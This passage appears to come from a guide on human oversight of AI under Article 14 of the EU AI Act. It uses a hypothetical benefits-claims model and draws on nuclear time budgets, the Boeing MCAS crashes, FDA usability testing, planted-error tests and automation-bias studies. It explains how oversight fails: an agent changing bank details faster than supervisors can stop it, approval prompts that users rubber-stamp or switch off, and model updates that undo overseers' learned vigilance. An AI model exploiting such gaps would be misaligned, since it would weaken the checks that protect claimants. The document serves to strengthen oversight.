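- It calculates the time available, allowing for differences between fires. The simplest way is to assume the worst, for example that the fire destroys everything in a room at once and that the detectors respond late.
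- It times a crew carrying out the action. The clock runs while the crew confirms the fire, finds the right procedure, collects radios and tools, walks to the valve, turns it and checks that the water is flowing. The plant should not choose its most recently trained crew and let it rehearse.
- It compares the two times.
- It shows that enough time is left over for whatever the demonstration could not reproduce, such as smoke, a locked door, a stiff handwheel, or a person who works more slowly under stress.

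If a manual action takes too long, the plant can send more people or store the tools beside the valve. If that doesn't help, it has to protect the equipment in some other way. One plant's evaluation, *Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions*, is 98 pages long and includes photographs of the equipment operators have to handle.

The fourth step raises the question of how much extra time is enough. The NRC found no data that would answer it, so in 2004 it asked six experts to work through examples. In one, two workers took 24 minutes to protect a cooling system in a demonstration, and the experts estimated that the task would take 28 to 46 minutes in a real fire. Much of the disagreement was over closing a single valve, which took four minutes in the demonstration and an estimated 5 to 14 in a real fire. In a harder version, the demonstration took 32 minutes and the estimates ranged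 from 43 to 60. The panel concluded that the time available should be at least twice the demonstrated time, partly so that workers could correct their own mistakes.

The NRC later abandoned the rule it had wanted this figure for, and the guide warns against treating a factor of two as a fixed requirement. Six people's judgement is thin evidence, and the guide notes that panels can suppress minority views and that operators tend to overestimate how fast they work. The method is more useful than the number, since a provider can list what its own demonstration left out and estimate the minutes for each item.

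The American Nuclear Society's standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 instead set minimum times for operators to respond. According to GlobalSpec's summary of an earlier edition, a plant's safety analysis could count on an operator only if the design provided at least these times and a single wrong manipulation would not push the plant past its design limits. In 1995 an advisory committee told the NRC not to rely on the 1994 edition to settle the matter, because its technical basis was not available for review. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how to identify, calculate, validate, track and document time requirements. ANS reaffirmed it in October 2024.

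Plants have also got the time budget wrong. NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) describes how the Salem plant in New Jersey assumed that operators would have 11.3 minutes to switch the emergency cooling to a new water source, a job with more than ten manual steps. Nobody had timed a crew handling the most demanding case, in which one valve fails to close, because the plant's simulator couldn't reproduce that failure. The analysis also left out operator errors. At Prairie Island in Minnesota, the company calculated that operators would have more time by assuming that a canal not built to withstand earthquakes would remain usable for an hour after one. The NRC took enforcement action.

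The claims company could easily make the Prairie Island mistake. For example, it might assume that a wrongly refused family can live on its savings for a month, which would make a slow review look fast enough.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and at steep angles they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added a function called MCAS, which moved the stabiliser at the tail to push the nose back down. A high angle reading from either of two sensors was enough to trigger it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later.

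According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated when it shouldn't, pilots would readily recognise the movement, immediately act to relieve the force on the controls, and follow the memorised procedure if necessary. These assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, and Boeing relied on them to classify the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

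Boeing tested the assumption with pilots in a simulator. It moved the simulated stabiliser as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause this, so the pilots saw none of the other warnings that such a sensor would set off.

The crew of Lion Air flight 610 faced all of these at once on 29 October 2018. One sensor read about 20 degrees too high. As the aircraft lifted off, the captain's control column began to shake to warn of a stall, and the instruments on the two sides showed different speeds and altitudes. MCAS then pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each push, but only partly for the last few, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019 the same chain of events began on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. That crew used the cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser motor, but by then the aircraft was badly out of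 trim. The data suggest that the pilots later reconnected the motor. MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people.

The Lion Air pilots reacted to each push quickly enough, but they didn't have time to work out why the pushes kept coming because they also had to deal with the other alerts. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew faced the same fault, worked through three checklists, used the cutout switches, and landed safely. The response was feasible but not reliable by the nuclear definition.

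While the accident investigations were still under way, the NTSB concluded from preliminary reports that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for the effect of several simultaneous alerts. It made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted manufacturers to reassess every system, on the 737 MAX and other large aircraft, for which they had assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly, and to consider all the alerts that might accompany a failure. It also recommended that the FAA develop validated methods for testing such assumptions, write them into its rules, require tools that help crews identify the most urgent action, and alert regulators in other countries. A study by the FAA and industry had already found in 2002 that the existing ways of assessing human error were unsatisfactory.

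The FAA let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors, activates only once per event, and never pushes the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up. The outcome now depends less on how fast the pilots react. In December 2020 Congress passed a law barring the FAA, starting two years later, from certifying new airliners unless their alerting systems helped crews prioritise their actions. Congress later exempted designs whose applications were already pending, including two further versions of the 737 MAX.

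### Seventeen minutes for a flagged claim

A caseworker does not have to save an aircraft within minutes, but her time is limited too. The 650 flags a week at the early model's lower threshold leave the five caseworkers about 17 minutes each if they do nothing else, and a proper check takes 20. Suppose the company timed experienced caseworkers and found that those 20 minutes break down like this:

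| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Read the form and the flag | 3 |
| Compare the payslips and other documents with the form | 7 |
| Look up the rule that applies | 4 |
| Decide, and write down the reason | 6 |

In 17 minutes, a caseworker can do most of this if she writes shorter reasons. But the caseworkers also have to handle the other 9,350 claims. If each of those gets only 38 seconds, about eight minutes remain for each flagged claim. In that time she could read the form and open the payslips, so she could still catch an applicant who entered three months' income as one month's. She couldn't work through a self-employed person's accounts, check whether a rule had changed, or phone an employer. If one of the five caseworkers is ill, the time falls to less than five minutes, which is not enough to compare the documents properly.

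Doubling the demonstrated time, as the nuclear panel suggested, would mean 40 minutes per flag and nearly 12 caseworkers for the flags alone. That is probably too cautious. The doubling allows for an unusually slow response in a single emergency, but over hundreds of checks, slow and quick ones largely cancel out. The agency still needs a reserve for things that slow everyone down at once, such as sick leave, a change in the law, or the backlog at the start of each month. The company can measure these from the agency's past records.

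The time budget also applies to single events. The agency's alert for an unusual number of refusals reaches a senior caseworker at 3 p.m., and the letters go out at 6 p.m. According to the alert's record, she should look for changes since yesterday, open ten of the refusals, and hold the letters. If she needs 15 minutes to notice the alert, 20 to look for changes, 200 to check ten refusals at 20 minutes each, and five to hold the letters, the whole sequence takes four hours, one more than she has.

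Five caseworkers could share the ten checks and finish the sequence in 80 minutes, but only if all five were free. It is better for the overseer to hold the post first and investigate afterwards, because she then needs only 20 minutes, or 40 with the margin doubled. This order is acceptable because a false alert only delays correct letters by a day. Reading the alert record alone would not have revealed the problem, since every step in it looks reasonable.

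### Where the budget breaks down

Time available starts at the first sign of a problem, and some errors give no sign until the harm has occurred. Suppose the agency wrongly refuses a family's claim on 1 March, the rent is due on 15 March, and the family wins its appeal in the middle of May. The first sign reaches the agency two months after the family needed the money. More caseworkers would not help, because they would have nothing to react to before then.

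Other systems act faster than anyone can follow. Suppose the agency uses an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, to update claimants' bank details from scanned letters, and it makes one change every two seconds. Even with a working stop button, which Article 14(4)(e) requires, a supervisor who needs a minute to realise that the changes are wrong and another half-minute to stop the agent will let 45 of them through.

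One response to fast systems is to make the agent ask permission before each action. The person can then take as long as she likes to decide, but in practice she may decide very quickly. If a caseworker has to approve 200 actions a day, reading each request for 30 seconds takes 100 minutes, while clicking "approve" after two seconds takes less than seven minutes in total. Nearly every action will be harmless, so for weeks she will save an hour and a half a day by clicking quickly and see no disadvantage. Some tools also let users turn the requests off.

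The approval rate is a poor measure here, as it is for the caseworkers' recommendations. The provider would learn more by recording how long each request was open and whether the user looked at the details before approving it. The provider should also ask for approval much less often. With ten requests a day, limited to actions that nobody can undo, the same caseworker could spend ten minutes on each in the same 100 minutes.

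### Delays, limits and later review

If overseers need more time than they have, the provider can delay the effect of a decision. If refusal letters went out after three days instead of the same night, a caseworker who had second thoughts could still withdraw one. A delay only helps if someone looks at the case again or new information arrives in the meantime. The agency can get new information by writing to the claimant first: "We have read your monthly income as 3,600 euros and intend to refuse your claim. Please tell us by 14 March if this is wrong." The claimant knows her income better than anyone at the agency and has a strong reason to check.

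This shifts part of the work onto claimants, and some of them will not open the letter or understand it. People who filled in the form in a second language are the most likely to need the notice and among the most likely to misread it, so the agency should translate it. If a claimant doesn't reply, the agency should phone them rather than assume they agree. Someone with no income can't wait weeks for a decision, so a long delay may require provisional payments.

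The second option is to limit how much a system can do before a person checks its work. Caseworkers approve about 44 refusals on a normal day. If the program stopped releasing refusal letters after 60 until a senior caseworker had checked a sample, a fault that produced 130 refusals could send out only 60 before the check. For the agent that changes bank details, the provider could set a limit of 20 changes per batch, with no payment to a new account until someone has reviewed the batch. The limit should depend on how much harm the agency could repair at once, not on how much the software can handle. These limits miss slow faults, such as an error that adds five wrong refusals a day, because the daily total stays below 60.

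Review after the fact can find slow faults, and it is the only option once a decision has taken effect, but it must finish before the harm becomes irreparable. If a landlord can begin eviction after two months of unpaid rent, a review that finds the error after three months can return the money but not the home. The agency would then have two months from the first missed payment. To leave a margin, it should aim to review a sample of refusals, correct any pattern of errors and pay the affected families within about four weeks. Refusals that could lead to a household losing its home should not depend on a later review.

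Where none of this leaves enough time, the remaining options are to automate the safe response or keep the system from making the decision. Automatic responses are usually more dependable than people under pressure. In a rough calculation from 1982, NRC's *Item B-17* assumed that trained operators fail about once in 100 attempts under high stress and once in 1,000 under less stress, while automatic safety controls fail about once in 10,000. It described the uncertainties as very large. An automatic control is also more dependable only if it can recognise the dangerous condition. The claims program can reliably count 60 letters and stop, but it can't recognise a wrong refusal.

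The draft European standard on oversight appears to allow all these measures. In DIN's table of contents, the clause on the reaction timeframe comes after the one on identifying risk scenarios and before the one on selecting measures. If the text follows that order, a provider will have to work out the time available before it decides how people will oversee the system, much as a nuclear plant does. The draft also devotes about two pages to retrospective review and about one each to alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring.

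The clause on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible is harder to assess from its title. It could require stronger safeguards for such systems, or only a written explanation of why nobody can intervene. The second reading would be hard to reconcile with Article 14, which has no exemption for fast systems, although its requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider that claims intervention is infeasible should at least record the calculation behind that claim, including the system's speed, the measured reaction time of real overseers, and the largest number of actions that could take effect before anyone stopped them.

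## Testing whether overseers catch errors

A caseworker with twenty minutes, a clear screen and a working override button may still approve a wrong refusal. The company can test this by giving her one to review and seeing whether she approves it. Makers of medical devices, nuclear plants and aircraft all run trials like this before a product goes into use. They differ mainly in whom they test. Device makers test single users, nuclear plant makers test whole crews, and aircraft makers test pilots in a simulator.

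### Fifteen users in each group

The FDA sets four conditions for the final test of a medical device. The participants represent the real users, they perform every critical task (one where a use error could cause serious harm), the interface is the final design, and the surroundings are realistic enough for the results to carry over to real use. The test can include dim lighting, interruptions and several alarms at once.

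The manufacturer decides how many people to test, but the FDA's 2016 guidance gives 15 as the general minimum. The minimum applies to each distinct group of users. Groups are distinct if they do different tasks or have characteristics that would make them handle the device differently. The claims system has three groups: the caseworkers who decide claims, the senior caseworkers who compare refusals and can hold back the post, and the managers who set the threshold. The minimum is therefore 45 people, none of whom should work for the company. According to the consultancy Emergo by UL, the FDA revised its guidance in August 2026 but still expects tests with each distinct group.

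Much of the FDA's advice aims to keep participants from performing better in the test than they would at work. The person running the test should not help them. They may look at the manual, but nobody tells them to. They shouldn't think aloud, as designers often ask people to do in earlier tests, because real users don't. They receive the same training as real users, then wait between an hour and several days before the test, because people forget what they have learned. The delay matters when testing for automation bias, because caseworkers who hear a talk about it will probably check carefully an hour later, but the company needs to know how they check a month later.

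Afterwards the tester asks each participant open and neutral questions about every error and close call. Some participants make several errors without noticing any. The FDA sets no pass rate. If a better interface could prevent a serious use error, that is a reason to change the interface, even if only one participant in 15 made the error. The manufacturer then tests the changed part again. It can't just promise more training or a clearer manual, because the FDA wants data showing that these work. The same requirement for data would suit Article 14, since a training course is the cheapest response when overseers miss errors in a test.

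### Whole crews and simulated flights

In the US nuclear regulator's review model, integrated system validation is the last test of a control room before construction ends. By then the applicant has checked on paper that the interface supplies the information and controls needed for every task and follows the design guidelines. Complete crews of operators who had no part in the design then work through realistic scenarios on a simulator that reproduces the control room and the plant's behaviour. The scenarios include accidents, failed instruments and displays, and periods of very heavy work.

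Observers record what happens to the plant, what the operators do, how well they understand the situation and how heavy their workload is. The applicant sets pass criteria for some of these measures in advance and uses the others to explain failures. If a crew fails one of these criteria, the applicant has to resolve the problem before the design can pass.

This kind of test can find problems that testing users one at a time misses. At the agency, five caseworkers and a senior colleague could work through a simulated Monday with a full queue and constant phone calls. Partway through, a manager would lower the threshold, and the number of recommended refusals would double. The company would learn whether anyone notices and whether a caseworker with doubts knows whom to tell.

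EASA's guidance on cockpit equipment accepts several kinds of evidence, from comparison with equipment already in service to trials in a simulator and in the aircraft. A simulator lets pilots face failures too dangerous to produce in flight, but it only tests how they respond to the conditions engineers include. Boeing's MCAS tests, for instance, left out the alerts that a faulty sensor would set off. A company testing its claims system can make the same mistake by planting a wrong recommendation without whatever would accompany it in service, such as thirty similar recommendations on the same morning.

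### What fifteen users can show

Suppose a flaw in an interface causes trouble for a share p of users. One randomly chosen participant escapes it with probability 1 − p, and all n participants escape it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the test reveals the flaw at least once is therefore:

Chance of seeing the problem = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Share of users affected | 5 participants | 15 participants | 50 participants |
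|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 83% | 99.5% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 41% | 79% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 5% | 14% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 5% |

Slides on the website of the US National Academies give five to eight users per group as enough for early tests, with a high probability of catching more than 80% of usability defects. They give 15 to 25 for the final test. Groups of five to eight are this effective only for common defects. Five users have an 80% chance of revealing a flaw if it affects at least 28% of users, and eight users if it affects at least 18%. Small tests are still useful during design, because the company can fix the obvious flaws and test again.

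If none of 15 participants fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18%, because at that rate 15 successes in a row would happen about one time in 20 (0.82^15 ≈ 0.05). Control-room crews are scarcer than nurses, so a test may include only six. If all six succeed, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 39%. Bringing the limit below 1% would take 299 participants without a single failure.

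The FDA asks for a qualitative analysis of the test, not a measurement of the failure rate, and notes that clinical trials generally need much larger samples to produce statistically significant results. Fifteen people are enough to find many flaws in a screen, because a flaw such as a faint decimal point on an infusion pump is present for every nurse in every session.

A model makes errors only on certain claims, so a random sample may miss them. Suppose 15 caseworkers each decide ten claims drawn at random from the agency's 10,000 weekly claims. If the system wrongly recommends refusal for 1% of all claims, there is a 22% chance that none of the 150 test claims contains such an error. An error that affects five claims a week, such as a misread contract for seasonal workers, would have only a 7% chance of appearing. If it did appear, one caseworker would see it, and her decision would reveal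 little about how the others would handle it. Adding participants would be expensive, so the company has to choose the errors and put them into the test itself.

### Telling right recommendations from wrong ones

Once the company knows which recommendations in a test are wrong, it can calculate two rates. The detection rate is the share of wrong recommendations caseworkers reject, and the wrongful override rate is the share of correct ones they reject. In the example of 250 recommendations, the caseworkers rejected 20 of the 100 wrong ones (20%) and 10 of the 150 correct ones (7%).

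Neither rate alone shows how well a person catches errors. A caseworker who rejects three in ten recommendations without reading any of them would catch about 30% of the errors and appear to be a better overseer than her colleagues.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose signal detection theory as a way to deal with this. The theory separates sensitivity, meaning how well a person can tell errors from correct outputs, from response bias, meaning how readily she reports an error on given evidence. The usual measure of sensitivity is:

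d′ = z(detection rate) − z(wrongful override rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means the person can't tell the two kinds apart. For the caseworkers, d′ is −0.84 − (−1.50) = 0.66, which is poor. If someone catches every planted error, z is infinite, so analysts usually count half an error as missed.

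Suppose the company tries two changes and gets these results:

| | Detection rate | Wrongful override rate | d′ | Entitled families refused | Ineligible people paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present screen | 20% | 7% | 0.66 | 80 | 10 |
| Warning that the system is often wrong | 40% | 18% | 0.66 | 60 | 27 |
| Payslip shown beside the figure | 60% | 7% | 1.75 | 40 | 10 |

The warning doubles the detection rate, but only by making the caseworkers more suspicious of every recommendation, so they also reject more correct ones. With the payslip on the screen, they can see which recommendations are wrong. The warning may still be worth having, because it prevents 20 wrongful refusals while causing 17 wrong payments, and most people would consider the refusals worse.

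Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act may encourage providers to accept more unnecessary corrections in exchange for fewer missed errors. Article 14 mentions the risk of relying too much on a system but not the risk of relying too little, so a provider has a reason to design for overseers who correct too often. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the deployer then bears the cost, and that excessive corrections can also violate the rights of the people affected. If a provider reports the rates of both missed errors and unnecessary corrections, readers can see this trade.

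Signal detection compares overseers' judgments with a correct answer, and questions of fairness may not have one. Laux and Ruschemeier retell an example from Langer, Baum and Schlicker. The provider of a recruitment system specifies that the selection rate for women should be at least 80% of the rate for men. The system invites three of ten women and four of ten men, so the ratio is 75%. This is an error by the provider's rule, but an overseer could reasonably consider the process fair, since inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. The provider's figure also doesn't bind her, because EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on statistics. The claims company therefore has to decide how large a difference in refusal rates counts as an error, and explain why, before it tests whether senior caseworkers notice such differences.

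### A test for the claims system

A test of the caseworkers could look like this:

- Participants: 30 caseworkers from several agencies, including some who barely meet the minimum profile. The first 15 decide the test claims without the system, and the other 15 decide the same claims with it. Henry and Forton report that the FDA's draft guidance on AI devices suggests a similar comparison in some cases, between people working with the AI and people using a comparable device without it.
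- Claims: 40 past claims that the system recommended refusing, with names and other details changed. Two experienced caseworkers have decided each one separately without seeing the recommendation, and a third has settled their disagreements. Leaving out the disputed claims would make the test too easy.
- Errors: 16 of the 40 recommendations are wrong, the same share as in the agency's example. They are mistakes that the model really made, chosen from the error classes, subgroups and input conditions in the risk analysis. If the company simply reversed some correct decisions, many would look absurd, and caseworkers would spot them too easily.
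- Evidence: each of the 16 files contains something that reveals the error. The company reports errors that leave no trace in the file separately.
- Conditions: two working days, with phone calls, the usual daily target and about 20 minutes for each claim. The first few recommendations are right, so that participants can build up some trust, as they would in service.
- Instructions: participants learn that the system can be wrong, which caseworkers should know anyway. The company tells them only afterwards that it was counting the errors they caught.

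The FDA advises manufacturers not to time tasks unless speed matters clinically. Speed does matter for the agency reviewing the claims, because a detection rate measured at 20 minutes a claim does not show what the rate would be at eight. The company should publish the time per claim along with the detection rate.

The company also has to set a pass mark before the test. A defensible rule is that caseworkers must not make more wrongful refusals with the system than without it. If the first group refuses 30% of the entitled claimants in the sample, as in the earlier comparison, the second group has to catch at least 70% of the wrong recommendations. The 15 caseworkers in that group see 240 wrong recommendations, and they would have to catch about 180 for the company to claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is above 70%. The actual number needed is somewhat higher, because one person's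 decisions tend to resemble each other and the first group's 30% is an estimate. At the present detection rate of 20%, the system would fail.

The company then asks each participant about the errors she missed, because caseworkers may approve the same wrong refusal for reasons that need different fixes. One may have opened the payslip but compared the wrong month, and a clearer layout would help her. Another may have wanted to reject the recommendation but given up after the seventh click, and she would need a shorter procedure. A third may never have opened the payslip, and a fourth may have noticed the difference but assumed that the system had information she didn't. The problem in these last two cases is automation bias, which the company could try to reduce by asking caseworkers to enter the income from the payslip before the recommendation appears.

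According to Henry and Forton, an appendix to the FDA draft lists details to consider in usability evaluations of AI devices. They say that evaluations should assess whether users know when to apply an output and when to exclude, override or question it. In their example of a sepsis prediction tool, the manufacturer should check that clinicians understand what triggered an alert and how confident the AI is. A caseworker may answer such questions correctly in an interview and still miss the errors in her queue, so the company should supplement the count of planted errors with interviews rather than replace it.

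### How many errors to plant

Suppose a later version of the system is much better, and only 5% of its recommendations are wrong. A test that still planted errors in 40% of them would give the company many errors to count, but participants who found three errors in one morning would start looking for a fourth. People miss a larger share of the things they search for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

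Signal detection theory helps to estimate how much this could matter. Suppose that in the test the caseworkers catch 60% of the errors and wrongly override 10% of the right recommendations, which gives a d′ of 1.53. Suppose also that in service their d′ is the same, meaning they can tell right recommendations from wrong ones just as well, but they override only 2% of the right ones because errors are rare. They would then catch 30% of the errors, half the rate in the test.

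A test at the real error rate avoids this problem but yields little data. Each caseworker would get only two errors in 40 recommendations, and the whole group would get 30. If they caught 18 of the 30, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 42% to 75%. To collect 240 errors at a rate of 5%, the company would need 4,800 checks, or 1,600 hours of work.

A reasonable compromise is to plant many errors when comparing two screens, since the extra vigilance should help both, and to run a smaller test at the real error rate before making any claim about actual use. The company could also track how often caseworkers reject recommendations in a pilot at the agency. Caseworkers who behaved as they did in the test with many errors would reject about 12.5% of all recommendations (60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones). A rate near 3.4% would suggest that they had become less suspicious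 and that the test result no longer applied.

A two-day test also differs from a year of office work. Wekenborg, Gilbert and Kather argue in *Examining human-AI interaction in real-world healthcare beyond the laboratory* (2025) that findings from laboratory studies often fail to carry over to clinical work, where time pressure, distractions and local habits are different. They consider measures such as error rates fairly easy to transfer to practice. They propose combining smartwatches, short questionnaires and observation to record how clinicians experience an AI system. That may reveal stress or fatigue, but a caseworker's heart rate doesn't show whether she has wrongly refused a family.

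### Two experiments with professionals

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign each of 50 mammograms to a standard category for breast images. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
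|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right. This gives the agency reason to doubt that six months in the job will protect caseworkers from following wrong suggestions. The radiologists also had more reason to be suspicious than they would have with a good system in a clinic, because 30% of the later suggestions were wrong.

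Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) came to a different result in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last of them with civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, they were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants were not. The researchers suggest that they were unusually alert to discrimination because the third experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results.

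The Dutch experiments tested whether people trust advice more because it comes from a machine, while the mammography study tested whether people follow wrong advice. The planted-error test should measure whether overseers follow wrong advice, because a family that loses its income is harmed just as much if the caseworker would have believed a colleague as easily. The Dutch result also suggests that recent news can change how overseers behave, so a company that tests just after a scandal may overestimate how well its overseers usually catch errors.

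### Checklists, tests and the duty of awareness

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum contrast checklists with empirical tests. In an empirical test, overseers monitor a system for a set period while researchers count the bad outputs the overseers detect, their interventions and their correct overrides. These tests require people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, results from one setting may not hold in another, and reliable conclusions may take several studies. One solution they suggest is to add an empirical test when a checklist's result isn't clear enough.

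A checklist can give a clear but wrong result. The agency could tick every box, for training, the stop button, the override button and the notice about automation bias, while its caseworkers accepted 80 of 100 wrong refusals. It makes more sense to use the checklist first, to reject systems without a working override, and then test the rest. The test described above takes 30 caseworkers two days each, or 60 working days. A company that sells to dozens of agencies can afford that, but a small provider with one customer may not be able to. A shared set of test claims, perhaps from a public body, would help such providers.

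Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that without concrete standards, a provider can justify almost any form of oversight afterwards as the best possible. Setting a pass mark in advance makes this harder.

Whether the law requires such a test depends partly on what "remain aware" means in Article 14(4)(b). Laux and Ruschemeier argue that providers have to take proportionate measures that actually reduce automation bias, and that a notice is not enough. They reason that the requirement for effective oversight loses its meaning if nobody assesses whether the measures made overseers aware. On their reading, the occurrence of bias could be evidence that a provider failed to take such measures. Article 14 does not apply yet, so no court has tested this argument.

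Laux and Ruschemeier also find that the Act gives the explicit duty to the wrong party, or at least to only one of two. The deployer controls workload, training and accountability, which affect automation bias. They therefore think it plausible that deployers, who must appoint competent and trained overseers, share the duty for the causes they control. If the agency gives its caseworkers half the time per claim that the company allowed in its test, it should have to show that they still catch errors.

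Automation bias is hard to prove in a particular case. A refused claimant has only one decision to point to, which is rarely enough to show whether the caseworker followed the machine or made her own mistake. An experiment after the event would probably cost too much, so Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the records, such as what the overseers were told and how many seconds each decision took. Those experts would have much better evidence if the overseers had been tested with planted errors before the system's release.

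Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the AI Act's harmonised standards refer to the current state of research. They say that empirically testing every oversight arrangement could be a "gold standard", but doubt that the standards bodies will want to prescribe anything so costly. The draft listed by DIN has a clause on testing, but the clause's title does not specify whether providers must test with real overseers.

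Companies may hesitate to run such a test voluntarily because the result could be used against them. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether the final decision on a loan depended decisively on an automated score, even if a person could decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can count as automated even where the provider and deployer have met the AI Act's duties on awareness. A claimant's lawyer who learned that caseworkers had accepted 80 of 100 planted errors could argue that the system was making the decisions. If the final European standard made the test compulsory, providers could no longer benefit from not knowing how often overseers catch errors.

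## Keeping the evidence valid after release

The planted-error test measures how well certain caseworkers oversee one version of the system on past claims. A year later the company may have retrained the model, the agency may have hired new staff, and the law may set a different income limit. Older industries have procedures for deciding when a change makes a test result out of date. Most of these procedures start when somebody asks permission to change something, so they work poorly for a system that can go wrong without anyone changing it.

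### How the older fields protect a test result

Under design control, before medical device makers release a change, they must review it, check that the changed device still meets its requirements, approve it and keep a record. Since 2 February 2026 the US rules have incorporated ISO 13485, the international quality standard for device makers, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*.

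A change to a device doesn't always require a new user test. The FDA's human-factors guidance asks the manufacturer to work out which user tasks the change affects, directly or indirectly, and to decide from that whether to test again. If the manufacturer of an infusion pump moves the start button, it should test whether nurses can still start the pump, but it doesn't have to retest replacing the battery.

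IEC 62366-1 has a shorter route for interfaces of unknown provenance, which are those developed earlier without adequate usability records. The manufacturer writes a use specification, reviews complaints and incident reports, identifies the hazards, checks its risk controls and evaluates the remaining risk. This route doesn't require new user testing. If the manufacturer later changes the interface, the changed parts go through the ordinary process.

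The claims company could reasonably use this route for a document viewer bought from another firm, because ten years of complaints would probably reveal a confusing scroll bar. It would be a bad way to clear the recommendations, because complaints only cover errors that somebody noticed and don't include families who never appealed.

Process plants apply a similar discipline to alarms, where nobody may change a setpoint without authorisation and a record. Nuclear plants also monitor their operators. Under the last of the twelve elements in NUREG-0711, a plant has to show that the conclusions from its control-room test remain valid over time. The plant tracks crew performance instead of repeating the whole test. It follows most closely the actions that matter most to safety, and tries to find a decline before it endangers the plant. Simulator sessions can replace real events that are too rare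 to measure. US operators also have to pass an operating test every year to keep their licences.

### What goes stale in a learned system

The model can change while the screen stays the same. If the company builds its system on another firm's general-purpose model, an update by that firm may alter the recommendations without any change to the company's own code. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) lists this among the risks that manufacturers should manage.

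The change may even happen in a different product. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hospital where one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to set its alert thresholds on the ward. When the first vendor recalibrates its model, the second system starts sending nurses different alerts, even though nobody has updated it.

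The claims can also change while the model stays the same. The hospital sepsis alerts rose by 43% in the first weeks of COVID-19, a sudden change that nurses noticed. A slow decline is harder to spot. *AEGIS*, a proposal for governing medical AI after release, explains that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture it because gradual degradation is not a reportable event.

Users also learn the system's tendencies. After a few months, caseworkers know that it misreads payslips, so they check those first and look less closely at the rest. This is good oversight as long as those tendencies stay the same.

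### How a better model can make the result worse

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested how updating an AI affects the people who work with it. They hired online workers to play a game in which an AI labelled objects as defective or not. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct label and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also have the game work out the right answer, which earned nothing. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed a pattern that players could learn, such as mislabelling blue squares. After 75 of the 150 objects, the researchers raised its accuracy to 85%.

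Players did better after the update if the AI made no new kinds of error. If it got objects wrong that it used to get right, they did worse than players whose AI had stayed at 80%, until they learned the new pattern.

The rewards explain why. Before the update, a player who has learned the old pattern accepts the 80 correct labels out of 100 and earns $3.20. Suppose the updated AI makes all 15 of its errors on objects where she had learned to trust it. She still accepts 80 labels, but now 65 are right ($2.60) and 15 are wrong (−$2.40), so she earns 20 cents.

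The experiment is old, and its players were new to the task and saw the result of every decision immediately. Caseworkers hear about their mistakes weeks later, if at all, so they would probably need longer to learn a new pattern.

Suppose caseworkers who see the payslip beside the system's figure catch 60 of its 100 wrong recommendations a week, as in the earlier test of that screen. They catch most of the payslip errors, because they know to look for them, but few of the others. The company then releases a version that still makes 150 correct recommendations a week but only 80 wrong ones. It reads payslips better, but it now often makes mistakes on claims from parents who share custody.

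| Per week | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 80 |
| Payslip errors caught (80%) | 48 of 60 | 8 of 10 |
| Other errors caught (30%) | 12 of 40 | 21 of 70 |
| All errors caught | 60% | 36% |
| Entitled families refused | 40 | 51 |

The model makes 20 fewer errors a week, but 11 more families wrongly lose their income. The update would do no harm if caseworkers caught at least 46% of the other errors, and the company can test whether they do before it releases the new version.

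Bansal and colleagues also proposed a way to measure the problem without users:

Compatibility score = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version gets right

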